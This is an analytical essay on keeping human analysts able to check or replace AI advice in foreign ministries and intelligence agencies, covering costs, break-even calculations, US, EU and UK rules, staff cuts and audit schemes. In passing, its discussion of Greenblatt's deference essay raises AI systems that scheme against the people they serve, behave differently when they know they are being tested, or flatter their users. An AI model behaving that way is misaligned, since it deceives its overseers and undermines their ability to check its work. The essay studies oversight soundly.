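Aviation authorities want pilots to keep practising manual flying. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors and that continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published similar advice the same year. Both were recommendations that airlines could follow in their own way.

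This comparison understates what practice would cost for analysts. Pilots are in the cockpit anyway, so flying by hand for twenty minutes costs the airline very little. When an analyst spends a day on an assessment that the AI could write in a minute, the agency pays a day's salary for it. Pilots can also practise rare emergencies in a realistic simulator. No simulator reproduces a foreign government nearly as well, although an agency can run exercises with old cases.

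A ministry that loses its AI also usually has hours or days to connect another, whereas pilots must take over as soon as an autopilot disconnects and can't install another company's in flight. The ministry's position would be closest to the pilots' if troops began to move the night it stopped trusting its AI, before anyone knew whether the second system had been given the same doctored reports.

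## What does keeping human analysts cost, in money and in time?

A ministry that wants human analysts ready when it needs them has to employ them the rest of the time too. It may also lose time, because work that waits for a human analyst takes longer. The officials who most want to speed up the adoption of AI worry more about the lost time than the money.

### The case for moving fast

CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) said in June, in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. He gave the CIA's own purchasing as an example. Before he took over, buying a new tool for the whole agency could take 24 months, and the security assessment took at least nine more. By the time staff got the tool, it was out of date, so the assessment had protected nobody. The CIA now aims to complete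 most purchases within six months.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment here means how well an AI does what its users intend. Hegseth also said the department now treats obstacles to fast adoption, including test and evaluation, as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

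In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a September article in the CIA's journal, former CIA analyst William Schlickenmaier warns that American intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it unless they change radically. A minister who can ask a chatbot about a neighbouring country's army and get an answer immediately may stop reading careful assessments that arrive two days later, and analysts can't correct anything if nobody reads their work. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that the problem is the traditional sequence of work, in which every handoff adds control but also delay, while policymakers now decide minute by minute.

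These are good arguments against slow procedures but weaker ones against keeping analysts who can work without AI. Ratcliffe himself said that "only people can decide which path to follow", and he promised that the CIA would take smart risks and correct course as it went. To correct course, an agency has to find out when its AI is wrong. Independent analysts are one of the few ways to do that on questions that events take years to settle or never settle.

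### When refusing to defer becomes uncompetitive

Ryan Greenblatt goes further in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in February 2026. He argues that as AI systems improve, it becomes increasingly uncompetitive, or even infeasible, to avoid deferring to them on a growing number of decisions. By deference he means AI systems doing virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions, which is much more than a minister acting on a forecast she can't check.

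His main concern is a period of very rapid AI progress, in which systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than thirty times faster than those experts. At that speed, an AI does a month of human work while an analyst spends one day checking it. A government that insisted on the check would fall behind a rival that didn't, even if the check improved every decision.

Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for deference to go well:

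- The AI systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people they serve.
- They need good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent, and must do good work on tasks that people can't easily check.
- They have to be honest with a group of people or a human-run institution, follow its orders and not interfere with its control over them.
- People should keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the world.

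Developers would mostly have to rely on tests of the systems' behaviour to establish this. The essay leaves aside several problems that could make these tests misleading, such as an AI behaving differently because it knows it is being tested.

Greenblatt warns that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and would much rather buy time for safety work. If that is impossible, he thinks rushed deference is probably the best option left, provided the systems are only slightly more capable than the job requires. He guesses that with a lead of perhaps a month, systems that start out well prepared would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

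He allows that if AI systems were ready for everything except strategic choices, people could make those choices until later systems were good enough. He expects human work to become very uncompetitive soon after that. He also doubts that reserving the highest decisions for people would much lower the standard AI must meet before people can safely defer to it. That is plausible, since those people would still get their facts from AI.

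For a foreign ministry in 2026, Greenblatt's conditions are a reason to keep independent analysts for now. The ministry can't find out whether its AI has good judgement on questions without feedback by asking it. Greenblatt suggests having people and AI systems work in parallel when the likely failures would be easy to detect and do no serious harm, and then deciding whether deference is worthwhile. A ministry can do this only while it has people able to do the work. His argument would count against keeping the analysts if AI advice became so good that they hardly ever found an error, or if rivals gained a lot by acting a few days sooner.

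In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber gives a more hopeful reason for relying on AI. If every government had a trustworthy AI adviser, and the advisers could follow and trust each other's reasoning, rival governments might all see that an uncontrolled race to build more powerful AI endangered them and agree to avoid it. Goldhaber also warns that the advisers might flatter their users or share their developers' biases, and that it might be too hard to confirm that their advice is wise. Any government that joined such an agreement would want to confirm it with its own people and evidence.

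### What the ministry pays for

Suppose the ministry spends $50 million a year to keep 200 analysts who can work without its AI, or $250,000 each, including pensions, offices and secure computers. These numbers are invented, as are the inputs to the calculations below, but they are large enough to test the sceptics' case.

The United States could easily afford the $50 million for 200 analysts, which is about 0.04% of what its government requested for intelligence in fiscal 2027. The government requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence programmes (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and another $50.0 billion for military intelligence (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). A small country would find the expense harder to bear, but it would also need fewer analysts.

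Security clearances take a long time but cost fairly little. The background investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs agencies outside the Pentagon $5,890, according to the trade blog post *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*. That is about 2% of the annual cost of one analyst. But ClearanceJobs reported in September that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that follows.

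The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts clearance investigations at 60 days, down from 157, but that figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The council also estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work before the final decision. Clearances are therefore tolerable for an agency that hires every year, but a serious obstacle for one that has cut its analysts and wants them back during a crisis.

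The ministry also loses whatever else these analysts could have done. If each would have produced $400,000 worth of other work a year, the true cost of the 200 analysts is $80 million a year, though the accounts show $50 million. The ministry can't easily hire more of them, because few people know a foreign army well.

Human analysts make mistakes and have political interests. A minister who dislikes the AI's 30% estimate can look for an analyst willing to write 5%, and is more likely to find one among 200 than among ten. Officials could also tamper with an AI's instructions, but an auditor can find the change if the ministry keeps proper logs. There would be no such record of a hint given to an analyst over lunch.

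Review by analysts can be worse than no review if it has stopped working. Suppose the minister's own questions would expose 5% of the AI's serious errors, but she stops asking them once she sees an analyst's signature on every assessment. If the analysts have lost the skill to find errors or only skim the text, and catch 3%, the ministry is paying $50 million a year to catch fewer errors than before.

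### How costly would an error have to be?

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the AI's advice is seriously wrong on a major decision. The analysts notice 30% of such errors, and leaders heed half of their warnings. The analysts pay for themselves if the loss they prevent exceeds:

break-even loss = yearly cost ÷ (chance of error × share caught × share heeded)

With these inputs, the break-even loss is $50 million ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50), or about $6.7 billion per error. The analysts would prevent one serious error every 133 years on average. Over ten years the ministry would spend $500 million for about a 7% chance of preventing at least one.

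The $6.7 billion is small compared with the cost of some decisions. The Iraq war cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars, so preventing one such war would pay for these analysts for thousands of years. But few of a ministry's errors lead to wars, and American leaders had a correct dissent about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002 and still invaded. A smaller team of ten analysts who caught the same share of errors would break even at $333 million.

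The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Main example | Less favourable value and break-even loss | More favourable value and break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious error | 5% | 1%: $33.3 billion | 20%: $1.7 billion |
| Share of errors caught | 30% | 10%: $20.0 billion | 60%: $3.3 billion |
| Share of warnings heeded | 50% | 20%: $16.7 billion | 80%: $4.2 billion |
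| Yearly cost | $50 million | $80 million: $10.7 billion | $30 million: $4.0 billion |

Doubling the chance of error, the share caught or the share heeded halves the break-even loss. The chance of error matters most because it is the most uncertain. Serious errors on major decisions might come once in five years or once in a century. The cost of the analysts makes the least difference, though budget discussions usually focus on it.

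The ministry can't do much about how often its supplier's AI is wrong, but it can influence how many errors its analysts catch and how seriously leaders take them. Giving analysts information that the AI didn't select, or a direct route to the minister, could therefore be worth more than a pay cut of the same proportion. If analysts caught 45% of errors and leaders heeded 75% of their warnings, each rate up by half, the break-even loss would fall to about $3.0 billion. Reaching that figure at the original rates would require cutting the cost of the corps by more than half.

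Better AI can make the analysts less valuable because it makes fewer serious errors, and those that remain may be harder for people to spot. If the yearly chance of a serious error fell to 2% and the analysts caught only 15% of errors, the break-even loss would rise to $33.3 billion. But leaders might also trust a better AI with bigger decisions, which would increase the loss from each remaining error.

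The calculation so far counts only the cost of the analysts. Suppose the ministry produces 100 major assessments a year, a human check delays each by one day, and each delay costs $500,000 on average. Delays would add $50 million a year. Suppose also that once every five years the analysts wrongly object to sound advice on a major decision. If leaders heed half of these false alarms and each unnecessary change of policy costs $1 billion, false alarms would add an average of $100 million a year.

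This calculation leaves out the analysts' value as a fallback. If a crisis without usable AI comes once in thirty years, and a working team is then worth $600 million, the fallback is worth an average of $20 million a year.

| What the ministry counts | Net yearly cost | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the analysts | $50 million | $6.7 billion |
| Analysts and delay | $100 million | $13.3 billion |
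| Analysts and false alarms | $150 million | $20.0 billion |
| Analysts, delay and false alarms | $200 million | $26.7 billion |
| All three, minus the value as a fallback | $180 million | $24.0 billion |

On these numbers, false alarms cost twice as much as the analysts, so sceptics should worry more about how often the analysts are wrong than how much they earn. But a minister who receives an objection can ask for the disputed reports and have someone else spend an afternoon reviewing them before deciding whether to act on it. If this eliminated four in five false alarms and let the correct warnings through, the cost of false alarms would fall from $100 million to $20 million a year.

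The result also depends on having 200 people do the work in full, and an agency could organise the capacity more cheaply than that.

### Minutes, days and months

A day's delay costs $500,000 on average, but the cost varies widely between decisions. Perhaps 95 of the ministry's 100 assessments could wait a day at no cost, while a day's delay costs $10 million for each of the other five. If the ministry skipped the check on those five, the break-even loss would fall from $13.3 billion to $7.0 billion, counting only the cost of the analysts and delay and assuming errors are equally likely in all 100. But if the five urgent assessments accounted for half of the serious errors, skipping them would gain nothing, because the break-even loss would stay at $13.3 billion.

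Ministries can estimate in the same way whether a check is worth the delay. If a serious error costs $10 billion, checking one of the 100 assessments reduces the expected loss by $750,000. Once the analysts are on the payroll, the check is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $750,000.

| Time available | Example | Useful work for human analysts | Effect of waiting four hours for a specialist |
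|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A missile warning | Testing the AI beforehand and reviewing its advice afterwards | The answer comes too late |
| Days | Signs of mobilisation | Checking the main evidence while officials prepare a response | Uses about 6% of a three-day window |
| Months | A treaty or a purchase of fighter aircraft | Writing a separate assessment at the same time as the AI | Uses about 0.1% of a six-month window |

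When a decision has to be made within minutes, a slow human check is useless. A quick one may be worse, because an officer with 60 seconds to review the AI's conclusion can do little except approve it. People have to work earlier, finding out which false signals mislead the system and deciding which actions it may trigger.

Operations that last minutes often depend on judgements that analysts can make in advance. Ratcliffe said that American forces had only minutes to capture Venezuela's president in January, and that they found him less than four minutes after landing. Nobody could have convened a panel of analysts during the raid, but analysts could have considered questions beforehand, such as how the guards would respond or whether an ally of Venezuela would intervene.

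With a few days available, the ministry can avoid most of the delay by taking the steps it can undo right away and having a specialist check the reports before it takes any others. If the AI reports signs of mobilisation, the minister can call the embassy and put her own forces on alert immediately. The specialist checks the reports that afternoon, and in the evening the minister decides whether to evacuate citizens or close the border. Waiting for every department to agree could use up the whole three days, so only one or two people who know that army should do the check.

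When the ministry has months to prepare, independent analysis need not cause any delay. Its analysts can start on the same day as the AI, and the ministry can compare the results before the negotiators leave. This also avoids the handoffs that The Cipher Brief criticized, since nobody waits for another's draft. Almost all of the cost is the analysts' time.

A ministry that gets instant answers may come to treat every question as urgent. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an article in the CIA's journal, the naval intelligence analyst Edmondson warns that digital systems that reward speed can gradually make it harder for analysts to deepen their understanding or hold back from a conclusion. The harm rarely appears as an immediate error. Most foreign policy decisions can wait a few days with little consequence, so a minister could guard against false urgency by asking what would happen if she decided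 later.

If AI development accelerates as much as Greenblatt expects, governments could have only days to make some decisions that now take months. Two separate assessments that take half a year would be too slow for a treaty about a technology that changes every week. The ministry would then have to do more of its independent work in advance, for example by agreeing now which evidence would show that a rival had broken a limit on AI training.

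### Leaders have always relied on biased experts

A defender of AI advice can point out that governments have never had neutral advisers. Generals exaggerate the threats that justify their budgets, scientists favour their own fields, and economists have political views. Ministers sometimes trust them too much or too little. Democracies have survived this, and nobody has proposed a second corps of 200 people to redo every general's work. On this view, an AI adviser that is somewhat slanted but much better informed would still be an improvement.

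In some respects AI advisers are easier to examine than people. An evaluator can test an AI directly for flattery, in a way no general would tolerate, by asking it the same question a hundred times, changing only what it is told about the minister's preferences, and seeing whether the estimate changes.

Leaders coped with biased experts by hearing from the navy as well as the army, the finance ministry as well as the generals, and opposition politicians who had found their own expert. They also usually understood enough of the subject to notice when an adviser's conclusion matched the adviser's interests. A general who inflated a threat had little influence over what other departments told the minister, and did not summarise the minister's other documents or take notes at her meetings. A single AI system could do all three, so its bias could reach the minister from several directions and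 look like agreement between independent sources.

The old arrangement had flaws. Many ministers understood very little of the science or military planning they approved, and rival experts sometimes made the same mistake, as most American intelligence agencies did over Iraq. A minister today could also consult rival AI systems, and on questions with a clear record of results, this may work better than consulting rival generals.

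The comparison with human experts is most reassuring while leaders can still follow an argument between advisers and recognise a bad answer. It gets weaker as subjects become too fast or too technical for that, which is also when Greenblatt expects the most pressure to defer. Ministers would then need someone who can follow the argument and has no stake in either side. That is a much smaller job than redoing every assessment, and two or three specialists on each major subject might be enough, provided they still practise reaching their own conclusions.

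## What do current rules and staffing decisions protect?

A government that wants independent specialists on each major subject can't count on its agencies to keep them, because managers often have reasons to cut them. It could make a rule instead. Rules about people and AI can impose three different duties. A review duty requires a person to look at the AI's output. A competence duty requires that person to be able to judge it. A capacity duty requires the agency to be able to do the work without the AI.

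In the foreign ministry, an official fulfils a review duty by reading the two pages about the annual exercise and signing them. A competence duty requires a specialist who would notice the field hospitals. Only a capacity duty would require the ministry to keep a team that could brief the minister by morning if the system failed, since a ministry could review every assessment for years without having such a team.

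### American intelligence agencies

The main American rule on intelligence assessments is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The directive grew out of the intelligence reform law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. That law required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and based on all available sources (Belfer Center, 2024).

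Under Directive 203, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements. They must also use fixed terms for probabilities, so the ministry's 4% would be "almost no chance" or "remote", and 30% would be "unlikely" or "improbable".

The directive doesn't mention AI, and ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no AI supplement to it. Agencies must evaluate their reports against the standards and train analysts in them every year. But evaluators grade the sourcing and argument of a finished report, so a well-made AI report could pass. No agency has to test whether its analysts could meet the standards without AI.

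The AI rules are in a separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505. The Biden administration issued it in its last week, and the Trump administration made what it called technical amendments. Directive 505 keeps staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. It also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Neither directive prohibits AI-written reports like the one the CIA announced in April.

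Directive 505 comes closest to requiring agencies to maintain their staff's capacity for independent analysis in its provision that staff "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate. Supporters of independent analysts could argue that staff can't replace an AI finding unless they can reach a judgement themselves. But an agency could also comply by giving staff the authority to override the system. The rest of the directive favours this weaker reading, because the only skills it requires agency heads to ensure are AI skills.

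The directive also requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice if it expects a change to its AI to seriously disrupt another agency's work. It doesn't require the other agency to be able to work without the system. Agencies can waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days. Both the notices and the waivers go to the intelligence community's chief AI officer. In July it was unclear whether anyone held that post, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

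The latest intelligence authorisation act is part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It requires training in the analytic standards to be a separate course that also teaches analysts how to report bias or political pressure. Five agencies must survey their staff about objectivity at least once a year for two years. These provisions help analysts disagree with a manager or an AI, but don't help them keep the skill to do so.

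The act's AI provisions require agency heads to evaluate how well their AI systems perform, and require the chief AI officer to set testing standards for common uses. The act's examples of these uses are machine translation and recognising objects in images, which are much easier to score than an assessment of a foreign government's intentions. The provisions don't restrict AI-written assessments or require anyone to measure what analysts can do without AI.

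Two less prominent provisions could do more for independent capacity. When the State Department closes an embassy or consulate for 60 days or more, the Director of National Intelligence must tell Congress how the closure affects intelligence. This draws attention to the lost information channel but doesn't prevent the closure. The Director must also study whether people who left an intelligence agency within the past five years could regain access to secrets with fewer checks. Easier access could help an agency quickly assemble a fallback team from its recent retirees.

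In the same act, Congress set staffing requirements for chaplains and for work on biotechnology threats, but not for analysts who can work without AI. The CIA must have at least six chaplains, fill vacancies quickly, give the chaplains no other duties and report to Congress every year on whether it complies. The Director had to count the staff working on biotechnology threats in each agency and plan how to secure enough.

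A bill for fiscal year 2027 would write Directive 203 into law and order a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### American civilian agencies

For the rest of the federal government, the White House budget office (OMB) set the main rules in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to services. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes enforcing sanctions and assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, but not forecasting what a foreign government will do.

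Agencies must ensure human oversight of high-impact AI and give its operators "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight". But the training only has to cover the AI system and how staff use it, so an operator could complete it every year without ever practising the underlying work.

OMB also requires agencies to have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. It doesn't require a plan for who would do the work afterwards, which a capacity duty would add.

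The right to appeal preserves some human skill as a side effect. When AI contributes to a decision that harms someone, that person must be able to get a timely human review when appropriate. An agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims therefore still needs officials who can decide a claim. Nobody has a similar right to appeal a wrong estimate of troop movements, so appeals don't preserve the skill of making those estimates.

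The memorandum doesn't cover AI used in national security systems, and OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow the high-impact safeguards but doesn't require them to. All these agencies have general plans for keeping essential work going after a fire or a cyberattack. Such a plan could include a team that works without AI, but an agency could equally plan to restore the system or switch to another.

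### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act sets out more detailed duties for human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

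Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment and border control. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says some other high-risk rules will start in 2028.

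Even then, the rules will hardly affect the kind of advice the ministry gets. The act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Annex III doesn't include advising a minister on foreign affairs.

One provision comes close to requiring an independent check. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But both people can see the AI's answer first, so they may both accept its mistake, like the radiologists in the earlier experiments.

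The EU's financial rules come closest to a duty to maintain capacity. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business. It must have "sufficiently tested" exit plans and identify other suppliers or ways to bring the service in-house.

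If this rule applied to the foreign ministry, the ministry would have to rehearse leaving its AI supplier, not just keep a plan on file. But it could pass the rehearsal by switching to another company's AI, as the Pentagon largely did after the order against Anthropic's models. The rule protects a firm from depending on one supplier but still allows it to depend entirely on AI.

Britain relies on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, including having "meaningful human control at the right stages" and the skills to use AI. A department that followed all ten would have people checking important AI output, but it might have no one who could do the analysis without AI.

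| Rule | Review duty | Competence duty | Capacity duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | None for AI | Yearly training in analytic standards | None | Doesn't mention AI |
| Directive 505 | Yes | AI skills | None, unless "replace" implies one | No test of unaided work |
| US intelligence act for 2026 | None for AI-written assessments | Separate course on analytic standards | None | Evaluates the AI, not the analysts |
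| M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Training on the system | Only a plan to stop using it | Excludes national security systems |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk AI | Yes | None | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU financial resilience act | None | None | Tested exit plans | Another AI supplier is enough |
| UK *AI Playbook* | Yes | Yes | None | Guidance only |

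None of these texts clearly requires a government agency to keep people who can reach a judgement without its AI.

### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

Without a duty to maintain analytic capacity, the number of independent analysts depends on ordinary staffing decisions. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that her office (ODNI) would shrink by more than 40% by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. She called the office "bloated and inefficient" and accused the intelligence agencies of leaks and political bias.

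Gabbard's plan closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote long-range assessments of global trends. Her office said that a draft of the group's next report had violated analytic standards to promote a political agenda. Without the draft, outsiders can't judge whether she was enforcing the standards or using them to get rid of unwelcome analysis. Either way, the standards for reports did not protect the analysts who wrote them.

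Congress continued the reductions in the act it passed that December. It ordered the Director to close the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and to propose a target size for the whole office. It also required a report on how many of the centre's staff had stayed, moved to another agency or left intelligence work. Congress could use that report to see where the expertise went, which it couldn't learn from a headcount alone.

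The Director also decided to transfer the National Intelligence University, which teaches intelligence officers, to the National Defense University. The Senate Intelligence Committee supports the move but says many questions remain, including whether the Director will help pay for staff and faculty. The decision could matter more than its size suggests, because an agency that loses analytic skill needs teachers to rebuild that skill.

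The State Department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers in July 2025. It told staff that it was targeting non-core functions and duplicative offices. These totals cover the whole department and don't show how many of those dismissed, if any, were analysts at INR, the department's intelligence bureau, which dissented over Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002.

Neither Gabbard nor the State Department gave AI as the reason for the cuts, so they are not evidence that AI is replacing analysts. But both wanted to eliminate duplication, and independent analysts duplicate work on purpose. In 2002, efficiency reviewers could easily have asked why INR was studying the same aluminium tubes as the CIA.

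Much duplication is still wasteful, and closing one of two offices whose judgements aren't independent may lose very little. Much of ODNI's work is coordinating other agencies, so some of the posts it cut may not have involved analysis. Someone would have to check which questions lost their only separate assessment to find out whether a cut removed independent capacity.

### Why an agency might leave this to managers

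An agency could argue that it shouldn't have a duty to keep independent human analysts because its managers know the work best. OMB tells agencies to match their precautions to the expected risk, "to reduce redundancy and unnecessary burden". A manager can see that one country desk needs three people who work without AI and another needs none, and can change those numbers when the AI improves. A law that fixed the numbers in 2026 might protect the wrong skills by 2030.

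The agency could also easily meet a legal minimum on paper. Congress can check a requirement for chaplains by counting them, but a list of 200 analysts doesn't show whether they can still work from raw reports. The agency might assign its weakest staff to the team, or require a yearly course that everyone clicks through. Its managers could reasonably argue that they would use the same money better if Congress let them decide how to spend it.

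This is a good argument against a fixed quota. But managers who will leave before the losses appear have little reason to prevent them, and current rules don't make the losses visible to anyone else. American intelligence agencies must evaluate their reports and AI systems, but they don't have to assess how well their analysts work without AI. Congress could therefore learn every year that the reports were good and the AI was improving, but not that fewer people were able to check either.

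## How could the capacity be kept without doing all the work twice?

If the law doesn't require an agency to keep analysts who can work without AI, and its managers gain little from doing so, the capacity has to be cheap enough to fund when budgets are tight. A corps of 200 analysts who redo all the work would cost the foreign ministry $50 million a year. Each of the six arrangements below provides part of what that corps would, for much less.

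| Arrangement | Check | Fallback | Basis for trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small permanent team that works without the AI | On its own subjects | Yes | On its own subjects |
| Analysts record a judgement before they see the AI's | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Fixed share of work done without AI | Hardly | Yes | If someone keeps the results |
| Random audits of AI assessments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exercises with the AI switched off | No | Yes | No |
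| Rotation, with tests of unaided skill | Indirectly | Yes | Shows how much the analysts' objections are worth |

### A small permanent team

The ministry picks the few subjects on which a wrong judgement would harm it most, such as a neighbouring country's army, and gives each to two or three analysts who never use its AI advisory system. They read the original reports, keep their own files and write their own assessments. They can still use a spreadsheet or a machine translator.

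This arrangement is the best fallback of the six, because the team does every week what the whole ministry would have to do in a crisis. An evaluator can also compare the team's forecasts with the AI's.

The evidence for such teams comes from historical cases. The State Department's intelligence bureau was right about Iraq's nuclear programme when most other agencies were wrong. Team B was also independent, but it was badly wrong about the Soviet Union. Neither case shows how often a small separate team improves on the main assessment.

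The team could easily be neglected. Managers will want their best people on urgent work and may send the team whoever they can spare. If nobody reads the team's assessments, its members have little reason to spend time on their own analysis when they could ask the AI. The ministry can watch for these problems by counting how often the minister's office asks the team a question and how often the team disagrees with the AI. If the team and the AI agree every month for a year, the AI may be right, but someone should find out whether the team is copying it.

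### A judgement recorded first

Before opening the AI's assessment, an analyst fills in a short form with an estimate, the main facts behind it and what would change it. The software locks the form and then shows the AI's answer. Filling in the form takes only minutes if the analyst already knows the reports. Comparing the two answers helps the ministry find the disagreements worth investigating, and over time builds a record of whether the analyst or the AI was right. But an analyst who only writes down a number gets little of the practice needed to do the work without the AI.

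In the experiments with radiologists, answering before seeing the AI's advice preserved the original answer but did little to protect the final decision. Recording the analyst's answer first also preserves doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. A ministry would want to know if its specialist has no idea whether the neighbour will mobilise, because then no human judgement supports the AI's confident estimate of 4%.

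A milder measure is software that makes people think about a task before the AI writes anything. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested this with 297 American workers. Each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a consulting client.

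For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants had extra panels on their screens. After they typed a request, the panels prompted them to specify what message they wanted to convey, to whom and with what result, and then how to divide up the task. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 participants had an ordinary chat window. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

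| | First brief, with panels | First brief, without | Second brief, after using panels | Second brief, never had panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, or about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. People who had used them also wrote better second briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations (about 0.07 points), and gave the AI clearer instructions. These gains are small. Another AI did the grading and agreed only moderately with human graders, although the human graders saw a larger benefit in the 107 briefs they read. Only about half of the participants returned for the memory test.

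Everyone in this experiment used AI for both briefs, so the results don't show whether the panels preserve the ability to work without AI. An AI also generated the panels' options, so an analyst who chooses from them has already let the AI frame the question. A ministry would do better to use a form written by people that leaves room for explanations it doesn't list.

People who had the panels found the AI less helpful and felt less in control, even though their briefs were better. Analysts may therefore dislike the form and rush through it. In the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants pasted in much of the task's wording instead of saying what they wanted, despite a bonus for the best briefs. An analyst in a hurry could similarly enter last month's AI estimate. The ministry can look for forms completed in seconds and for estimates that follow the AI's previous figure.

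### One day a week without AI

Analysts could do a fixed share of their assessments without AI, perhaps one day in five. The purpose is practice, so this mainly supports the fallback. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between assisted and unaided work, with feedback and increasingly difficult tasks, but doesn't test such a schedule.

Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough to maintain human skill. Park and colleagues, whose model predicts an abrupt collapse of that skill, write that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of it. But they base this claim on a computer simulation of 100 people, and the simulation's results contradict it.

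| Share of work done without AI | Skill at the end (full skill is 1) | Gain over no required practice |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% |

In Park and colleagues' model, people with 20% required practice keep less than a third of full skill. That is 92% more than they keep with no required practice, but the percentage is large only because the baseline is so low. Of the practice shares simulated, only 40% keeps skill above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient. In Caosun and Aral's model, skill eventually equals the share of work done without AI, so 20% practice would leave it even lower, at 0.2. Both models assume that people learn nothing from the work they do with AI.

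Experienced people may need much less practice than this. In Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial, experienced doctors had the detection software on throughout the inspection stage for several months and showed no clear loss of skill afterwards, though the software had never helped them much. Recruits probably need more unaided work because they have yet to learn the skill. A ministry could start with one day a week for recruits and less for everyone else, then adjust the amounts based on test results.

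If analysts choose their own tasks for the AI-free day, they will tend to save it for expense claims and easy updates. Someone else should pick the questions at random and hand them out before the AI has answered them.

### Random audits and their arithmetic

An auditor picks AI assessments at random, including those nobody has questioned, and checks each one against the original reports. This shows how often the AI is wrong.

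Suppose 2% of the assessments are seriously wrong, and auditors recognise 60% of the serious errors in the assessments they examine. One audit then has a 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2%, chance of finding a serious error. The chance that n audits all find nothing is 0.988ⁿ, so the number needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − error rate × recognition rate)

This gives 249 audits, which at half a day each take about 125 working days and cost roughly $140,000 in salaries and overheads. Deskilling raises that cost. If auditors recognise only 30% of serious errors, half the original rate, the number of audits and the cost both double, and the 498 audits take more than one analyst's working year.

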